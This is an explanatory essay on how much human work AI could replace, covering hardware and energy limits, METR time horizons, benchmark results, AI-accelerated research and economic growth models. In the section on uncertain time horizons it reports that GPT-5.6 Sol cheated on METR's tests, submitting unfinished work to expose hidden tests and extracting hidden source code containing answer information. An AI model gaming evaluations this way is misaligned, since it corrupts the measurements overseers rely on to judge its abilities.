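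If all 99 sites had B300 chips and ran at full power, they would supply about 20 million brain-equivalents at the middle estimate. Because machines can work day and night, that would match the working hours of 85 million people on a 40-hour week, or about 2% of the world's workers. The low estimate gives the equivalent of more than twice the world's workforce, and the high estimate gives fewer than a million people. These totals are on the high side because many of the sites have older chips.

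At the middle estimate, matching the working hours of everyone in the world would take about 860 gigawatts of such data centres, which would use roughly a quarter as much electricity as the world generates. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and projected just under 3% for 2030. On those figures, today's chips couldn't replace most human work by 2030 even if the software were ready, unless the brain needs much less computation than Carlsmith's middle estimate.

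However, Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that would more than triple it each year. Power is growing more slowly. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, less than twice what Colossus 2 already has. Unless companies add much larger sites or chips become far more efficient, the doubling will have to slow down.

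Chips are improving, partly because they use lower-precision numbers, but that source of improvement will run out. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin chips do about 3.5 times as many low-precision operations as NVIDIA's earlier GB200, but only about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations. Designers have gone from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones, and they can halve the size only twice more before reaching a single bit. Memory bandwidth rose about 2.8-fold, which should help with the waiting described above.

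The memory is also hard to supply. Each Rubin chip comes with eight stacks of specialised memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, so a gigawatt site would need more than three million stacks. Only three companies make this memory in volume, one company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips, and new factories take years to build.

Physical limits allow much more improvement than these trends suggest. A B300 uses about 200 million times as much energy on each operation as Landauer's principle requires for erasing one bit. An operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but probably still a factor of many thousands. Approaching these limits is difficult in practice because transistors are already close to the size at which they leak current, and moving data around a chip uses energy however small the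 transistors are.

Energy efficiency matters much more for replacing billions of workers than for running a single very capable AI system. A commenter on the post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* asks why developers couldn't simply use more power and materials, and for a single system they could. A brain uses 20 watts, and a company could easily pay for a thousand times that to run a promising AI scientist. But replacing billions of workers would multiply that extra power use billions of times. AI could therefore speed up research long before there was enough hardware for it to do most of the world's work.

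Coal let societies use more energy than their farmland could supply. Silicon could similarly let a society do more thinking than the people it can raise and train could do, but electricity, memory and chip factories would limit how much. Societies can expand all three much faster than they can raise a generation of children, though far more slowly than they can copy a file.

### Eighty years of fast arithmetic

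Computers have had most of these advantages for decades. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, could do 5,000 additions a second, and people have copied programs between machines since the 1950s. Speed and copying have not been enough to cause another industrial revolution. Their economic effects so far include spreadsheets and one short productivity boom around 2000.

The usual reply is that those computers weren't general. They did the arithmetic, and people still had to do the rest of the thinking. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part took. If an engineer spends 5% of her time on arithmetic, a computer that does it instantly lets her finish her work only about 5% sooner.

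This explains the past well, but it also weakens any argument that rests on hardware alone. Speed and copying multiply what a program can already do, but they don't enable it to do a job it can't do at all. The speed gap between neurons and microprocessors was just as large in 2014, when Bostrom published his comparison, yet no computer could then write a competent business letter. The figures for silicon suggest that a general system would have very large effects, but they give hardly any reason to think someone will build one.

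Generality is also a matter of degree, and the gains are largest near full automation. If machines did 60% of the engineer's job instantly, she would finish two and a half times as fast. At 95% she would finish 20 times as fast, and at 100% nobody would have to wait for her. Most of the benefit of cheap, copyable thinking comes from automating the last few tasks, so a system that does nearly all of a job could matter far less than one that does all of it.

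## How much human work AI systems can now do

The value of copying a digital worker depends on how much work each copy can finish. Current systems can finish long programming tasks by themselves, but they are much less reliable in ordinary work. Most of the good evidence comes from software and AI research, so it is of little use for judging how well they would do in nursing, teaching or plumbing.

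### Time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model usually finishes much sooner, so the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can keep running.

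METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times, fits a curve to the results, and finds the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

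The curve gives the odds of success on a task as (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the length at which the odds are even), and *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon a lot. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reproduces METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that *k* is about 0.8, and on the same curve GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But many employers need reliability closer to 99% than to 50%, at least where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot.

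| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | very wide |
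| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the test's range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | new set of tasks |

The first five rows come from a table METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. The next two come from METR's later measurements. The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information on METR's 20 November update.

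METR originally found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In the January table, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, and Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months in the new update. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, and a horizon of one working week would reach one working year in about 20 months.

### Why the recent values are uncertain

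METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. If a model passes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any in the set, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest.

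The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214.

Models have also started to cheat on tests. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same tools. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that Sol sometimes submitted unfinished work to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. METR considers neither of its estimates of Sol's horizon reliable. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, as it normally does, but can exceed 270 hours if METR treats the cheating differently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

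The November update adds much longer tasks, which should help with the first problem. But an estimate of how long a month-long task would take a person is harder to check than a measured time, and few professionals will do such a task just to be timed.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore took relatively little improvement in the models. The progress since then looks more impressive because it was made on tasks that do get harder with length.

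The trend is real despite these caveats. GPT-4 struggled with tasks that take a programmer ten minutes, and the best current models often complete tasks that take a programmer days. It is unclear whether the latest time horizon is 15 hours or 60, and how much of that ability carries over to other work.

### Hard tests that fell quickly

Other tests show equally rapid progress. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system in small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve every environment. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored 0.5% at the launch in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

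That last figure uses the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The lower score is the fair one to compare with other models' scores. The higher one is still informative, since a company that uses AI will also give it the best software available. The difference between the two scores does not show progress over time.

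FrontierMath Tier 4 tests AI systems on research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected it and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. The two scores therefore aren't strictly comparable, but no plausible correction would explain a gap that large.

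Anyone who predicted in early 2025 that machines would need decades to do such mathematics was wrong. But both tests use self-contained problems with a definite way to tell whether the system has succeeded. Such problems are also the easiest to train on, because a computer can check millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. Much paid work, however, begins with someone deciding what the problem is, and often nobody can tell for months whether the answer was good.

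### Ordinary work is messier

METR's own caveats limit what we can infer about jobs from its time horizons. It times people who start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced colleague could. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, with less robust data. It found that horizons followed similar exponential trends but were at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a 24-minute horizon in a field where its horizon was a hundred times shorter.

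The November update included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. I would not put much weight on the second result alone, because philosophers disagree about what makes an argument good. But METR designs tests of AI itself, so its staff should know a useful one.

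Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office work. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

OpenAI's tests of office work are more encouraging. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that its newest model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. This standard is demanding because a single wrong attempt counts as failure. Frey's verification tax would still apply, since nobody would know in advance which questions were in the other 37.5%.

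The most detailed figures on everyday use come from inside OpenAI and are self-reported. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates how often AI agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Work a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours for the October rates. METR's latest figure for GPT-6 Astra is roughly twenty times as long.

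In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, even after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools.

Part of the gap arises because METR compares AI with people who have never seen the project. An expert who knows it may finish up to ten times as fast, so companies would count the same task as much shorter. Naam accepts this but points out that it doesn't explain a 33-fold gap. Researchers also choose which tasks to give their agents, and they probably try harder ones as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, Naam is right that the company figures are a better guide to what AI can do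 at work today. Those figures also show success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripling in seven months, which suggests that progress has not stalled.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Newer evidence bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting politics or persuading others to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance decides so much of politics that even a perfect forecaster couldn't do much better than a good human one.

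An AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Entrants give probabilities for events in the news and receive points once the outcomes are known. The system finished ahead of most human entrants but behind several.

Even if an AI system won the cup, that would test only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Their prediction was about trained people, particularly teams with simple software to help them, and most entrants in the cup work alone. The questions also range well beyond geopolitics, and there are so few (about 60 in that summer's cup) that luck affects the ranking. A fair test would compare the accuracy of AI and a team of experienced forecasters on several hundred political questions. If AI had a small but consistent lead, Narayanan and Kapoor might still be right, because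 they predicted that it would not "meaningfully" outperform people.

Their prediction about persuasion has been less accurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These are trained people by any reasonable standard, so the study does test whether AI can outperform experts at persuasion. It doesn't quite test whether AI can get people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, and although a donation costs them money, they often give gladly and don't regret it. Persuading someone to send their savings to a fraudster would be a clear case, but no ethics committee would approve the experiment. The result doesn't refute the prediction, but it makes it much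 less plausible, because it would be odd if AI's advantage disappeared just when the request became harmful.

### AI that does AI research

Companies have measured AI's contribution to their own research more closely than to any other job. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

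OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. According to OpenAI's own November figures, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

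In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the company's AI agents. But most of the important ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came from people, according to a Russian account of the same report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agents at knowing which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

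In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and companies have released stronger models since. But the results match what OpenAI's staff describe, which is that agents are good at carrying out research but worse at judging it.

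Four researchers from METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure AI's effect on the pace of progress. METR published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, progress since October 2025 had been roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that AI could account for about 80% of the acceleration. If both central estimates are right, progress would have sped up by only about a fifth without AI.

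Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also worry that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. To its credit, METR disclosed the redactions and how much its conclusions relied on the redacted evidence, but readers still have to take much of the published report on trust.

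There are other explanations for the faster progress. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. He also notes that some of Anthropic's progress was catching up with its rivals. According to the Russian account, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. That is about 17% faster than the industry's rate since late 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks.

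METR also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, the kind of work where AI improves most easily. Progress on those tests could double in pace without judgement improving twice as fast. Cotra, a METR employee who didn't work on the assessment, takes the result much more seriously in her personal essay *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, though the company told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. The evidence supports a real speed-up at Anthropic, but whether it is 1.3-fold or threefold matters enormously if faster research compounds.

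### Work that needs hands

All of this work is done on a computer, but most jobs can't be done entirely on one. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. The other 63% require manual work or physical presence for at least part of the day. The jobs that could be done from home paid 46% of all American wages, and their share of jobs was lower in poorer countries.

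An AI system that could do every remote job perfectly but had no body would therefore fail one of Karnofsky's tests for transformative AI, which is whether it can do the work that earns half the world's wages. It might still pass if the desk work in physical jobs counted, such as a nurse's records or a builder's estimates. Some jobs also need a person for reasons other than dexterity. Parents who pay for a nursery, for example, want an adult in the room and might not accept even a very capable robot instead.

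Robots are already common where engineers can control the surroundings. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories had more than four million industrial robots in 2024. Most of them repeat a few movements on parts that arrive in the same place every time. Cleaning hotel rooms has been much harder to automate than calculus, because the mess is different in every room. Developers now train robots with methods similar to those behind chatbots, but the internet has far less data on how hard to pull a stiff drawer than on how to write a letter. And although a company can copy a robot's software in minutes, it has to build, deliver and repair each machine.

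Self-driving cars show how far physical automation has come and how long it takes. Google started its project in 2009. By September 2025, Waymo, the company that grew out of it, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, either carrying passengers or going to pick them up. Its own analysis found a far lower rate of serious crashes than among human drivers. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total equals about twenty minutes of the country's driving.

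## What happens to economic growth when machines do part or all of the work

If machines took over half of all tasks, output might rise by a third, double, or grow almost without limit, depending on how much production still relies on the other half. A bakery with a free, instant oven can't sell more bread than its drivers can deliver. Much of economists' debate about AI and growth is over how many such bottlenecks, or weak links, there will be and how long they will last.

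### An economy with two kinds of task

Imagine an economy that needs many equally important tasks. At first people do all of them equally well, so output is 1 in every task and 1 in total. Machines then take over a share *a* of the tasks and produce *M* in each, while people produce *H* in each of the others. Economists usually combine the two in this formula for total output, *Y*:

*Y* = [*a* × *M*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) × *H*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

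Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, people use only about 5% more of it relative to the others. The formula then becomes much simpler:

*Y* = 1 / (*a*/*M* + (1 − *a*)/*H*)

This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. Suppose machines can do as much of half the tasks as anyone could want, while people are as productive as before at the other half. The term *a*/*M* falls to zero and output is 1/0.5, or double what it was. If machines can do this for nine tenths of the tasks, output rises tenfold. If they can do it for all of them, the formula sets no limit on output, although land, energy and materials eventually would.

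If output doubled over 20 years because half the work came to cost nothing, that would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. With ordinary growth of 2% as well, output would grow by about 5.6% a year, more than twice the rate at which the world's output per person grew in the 20th century. That would be a historic change even though people still did half the tasks. Unlike growth since the industrial revolution, the extra growth would fade after the 20 years unless machines took over more tasks.

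These ceilings assume that people whose tasks machines take over add nothing elsewhere. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, each remaining task would have twice as many workers in the first case and ten times as many in the second. Output would then rise fourfold or a hundredfold. A hundredfold rise over 20 years would mean growth of about 26% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make this second assumption in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. The actual rise would probably fall between the ceilings and these higher figures, because only some accountants could retrain as nurses, and not quickly.

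The table shows the highest possible output, as a multiple of output at the start, for several elasticities.

| Elasticity | Half free, workers stay put | Half free, workers move | Nine tenths free, workers stay put | Nine tenths free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

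At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *M*^*a* × *H*^(1−*a*), and enough of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. If machines increased output a thousandfold in half the tasks, total output would rise about 32-fold, compared with just under twofold at an elasticity of 0.5. If they increased it only tenfold, total output would rise 3.2-fold, compared with 1.8-fold. The elasticity therefore matters most when machines become extremely productive, and the largest figures in the table require almost infinite productivity.

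### How tight the bottlenecks are

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, which implies severe bottlenecks. They start from studies of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because those estimates partly reflect machines taking over new tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. In the table, with nine tenths of tasks free and workers not moving to other tasks, the ceiling is 2.7 times current output at an elasticity of 0.3 and a thousand times at 0.75.

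Jones and Tonetti estimate that if all the work software does today were done with infinite productivity, American output would rise by at most about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, because software makes up only about 2% of the economy. If machines did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. This again assumes that displaced workers don't move to other jobs. If the displaced office workers doubled the labour in the remaining jobs, with no extra buildings or equipment, the same formula would give a gain of nearly half.

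The best evidence for tight bottlenecks comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would spend a growing share of their money on it. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income going to computers rose to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%. Farming followed the same pattern long ago, as food became cheap and people spent more of their income on other things.

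In an early model of AI and growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, tasks that machines make cheap shrink as a share of the economy, and tasks that are hard to improve take up more of it. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, whose example was a string quartet that needs as many players as it did in Mozart's day. In the model, growth can become explosive if machines can do every task, including research, but it can stay ordinary while they do nearly every task.

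However, the falling share of computers shows only that cheap calculation and data storage didn't remove the need for other tasks. It leaves open whether AI could do those tasks. If machines could do every task, human labor would not be a bottleneck, whatever the elasticity.

By the same reasoning, if some essential tasks always need people and everything else becomes nearly free, people earn almost all of the income, even though those tasks slow growth. Labour's share can fall towards zero if machines can do every essential task, as in Restrepo's model in Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026).

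### Why faster growth could arrive late

Suppose machines take over another 1% of the original tasks every year, each task becomes free as soon as it is automated, and workers move to the tasks that remain. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output grows by 2% in the first year, 4% a year after 50 years, and 23% a year after 90. Growth speeds up even though the pace of automation is constant, because each newly automated task is a larger share of the tasks that still limit output.

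Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, therefore expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future with a model in which automation speeds up invention and invention speeds up automation. In one scenario, machines improve as they have across American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Since infinite income is impossible, something the model leaves out would have to prevent it.

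The fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so it is a thought experiment rather than a forecast. The slow one depends on a history of automation that the economists call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate what share of them machines did each year. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines' and workers' yearly improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The economists also warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

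In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) says the two groups disagree largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints. But people who agree that weak links constrain growth can still disagree about how fast machines will remove them. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than they do, and mainly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

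In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, machines at first take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4% in their fast one. Jobs that Americans can do entirely from home account for 46% of all US wages. If AI took over all of that work within ten years, the rate would be about 6% a year, well above the fast scenario. Over 20 years it would be about 3%, between the two scenarios. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI can do office work and how quickly firms will adopt it.

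In a 2015 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth. He reasoned that if computers were replacing other inputs easily enough to cause it, economic statistics should already show signs such as accelerating productivity. Most of the signs were missing, and he concluded that explosive growth was not near.

The tests were sensible, and the falling share of income paid to computers suggests that at least one would still fail. But they give little warning if growth speeds up late. In the example where automation advances by one percentage point a year, growth is still only 4% after 50 years, and a statistician could easily attribute that to other causes.

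### Workers that can be built

Today an economy can invest part of its output in more machines, but it can't build more people to run them, so each extra machine eventually adds less output. An AI system that could do everything a worker does would remove this limit. Companies could build AI workers much as they build factories, and use what those workers produce to pay for more of them.

In the simplest version, growth depends on four numbers:

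growth = saving rate × (yearly output of an AI worker ÷ cost of building one) − share that wears out each year

Suppose an AI worker and its equipment cost $50,000 and add $25,000 a year to output. If society saves 20% of that output and invests it in more AI workers, each one pays for a tenth of another every year. Even without new inventions, their number then grows by 10% a year, or by 5% if 5% of them wear out each year.

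Erdil and Besiroglu work out a fuller version in which AI workers also need ordinary machines and buildings. They ask when it would produce explosive growth, which they define as world output at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. At 30% a year, output doubles about every two years and eight months. They combined Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation with 2023 hardware prices and got a cost of about $15,000 per AI worker. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is just enough for explosive growth.

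In the model, economic growth before subtracting depreciation is proportional to the saving rate. Halving the cost of an AI worker raises this growth by a little over 60%. The table applies this relationship to other costs.

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth if society saves 20% | Growth if society saves 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 30% | 60% |
| $30,000 | 18% | 37% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 12% |
| $1.5 million | 1.2% | 2.4% |

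Equipment in the one-gigawatt data centre described earlier costs about $30,000 per brain-equivalent at the middle estimate, so the second row is a better guide to current hardware than the first. The table's figures don't include wear. If everything lasted about five years, so that a fifth wore out annually, growth would be 20 percentage points lower. It would stay above zero only at 40% saving in the first two rows and at 20% saving in the first. But hardware is getting cheaper, and Erdil and Besiroglu expected its price to keep halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would cost a sixteenth as much after ten years, and growth before wear would be about seven times as fast.

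All of this assumes that the software exists and that an AI worker can do every job. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robot bodies, though they note that a factory robot for jobs like spot welding could cost around $100,000. They also ignore the effect of demand on chip prices. A society that spent a fifth of its output on chips and machines would surely push those prices up, at least until it built more factories.

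The same essay raises a subtler objection. If a country doubles its population, it produces about twice as much, but nobody is necessarily richer. AI workers don't consume goods, so their extra output has to improve life for a roughly fixed number of people, who don't want ten identical sofas. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people would live far better if they had what the richest already have, which requires no new technology. This answers the objection for a long stretch of growth, but not for beachfront houses or other goods in fixed supply.

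### When output pays for invention

Growth can also come from better technology, and many historians and economists credit this for most of the rise in income since 1800. Suppose researchers put in an effort *R*, and *A* is the level of technology, meaning how much a given set of workers and machines can produce. A standard formula, leaving out a constant, says:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

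The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves. If research effort *R* stays fixed, growth slows as the easy ideas run out. People have avoided this slowdown by adding more and more researchers. With λ at 1 and β at 3, research effort that grows by 4% a year keeps technology growing by about 1.3% a year.

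AI could make research effort rise automatically as technology improves. If research effort *R* rose in proportion to technology *A*, for example because better technology let the same chips run more AI researchers, the growth rate would be proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth would then accelerate if λ were greater than β. If λ is 1, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by about 41% when β is 0.5, but cuts it to a quarter when β is 3.

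Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that ideas have become much harder to find. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip growing at its historical rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Erdil and Besiroglu take from that study a value of about 0.32 for λ/β in the American economy as a whole. If research rose only in proportion to technology, growth would accelerate only with a ratio above 1, so 0.32 is far too low.

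But society could also use output to build more AI workers. If output rose by 1%, society could pay for 1% more research and build 1% more workers and machines. The research would eventually raise output by about 0.32%. If doubling every worker, machine and building doubles output, the extra workers and machines would raise it by another 1%. The total of about 1.32% is more than the original 1%, so each round of growth would lead to a larger one. Even if limited land or minerals reduced the contribution from workers and machines, growth would still accelerate as long as that contribution stayed above 0.68%.

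Something similar may have happened before the 20th century. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argued that this loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and that AI could restore it. This would explain both why growth accelerated for so long and why it has been steady since. But the figures for the distant past are largely guesses, and some economic historians give more credit to institutions such as property rights.

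Better AI researchers would also run into bottlenecks. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Benjamin Jones and co-authors estimate that research output in computer science and statistics could rise up to 15-fold if AI did all the non-physical work. In chemistry and biology, where someone has to run the experiments, it could rise three- or fourfold. With a ratio of 0.32, a lasting 15-fold rise in research across the whole economy would eventually make technology about 2.4 times as productive as it would otherwise be. This huge gain would happen only once unless research kept increasing.

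### AI that improves AI

AI research is the most likely place for the loop to start, because its results can directly improve the AI systems doing the research. The best recent attempt to measure the loop is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), in which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human staff or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

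The loop they study works as follows:

1. Researchers find better algorithms, so training a model of a given ability takes less computation.
2. Better algorithms produce more capable models.
3. More capable models add to the research effort, which leads to the next round of better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first link from recent years, when research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both roughly tripled annually. Tripling effort therefore seems to triple efficiency. For the second link, they find that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. For each round of the loop to produce as large a gain as the last, those 7 points would have to triple research effort again, which they calculate would require each point to add at least 15% to research productivity.

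Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the third link, so they use a rough check. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably exaggerated, in which case the true figure is even lower.

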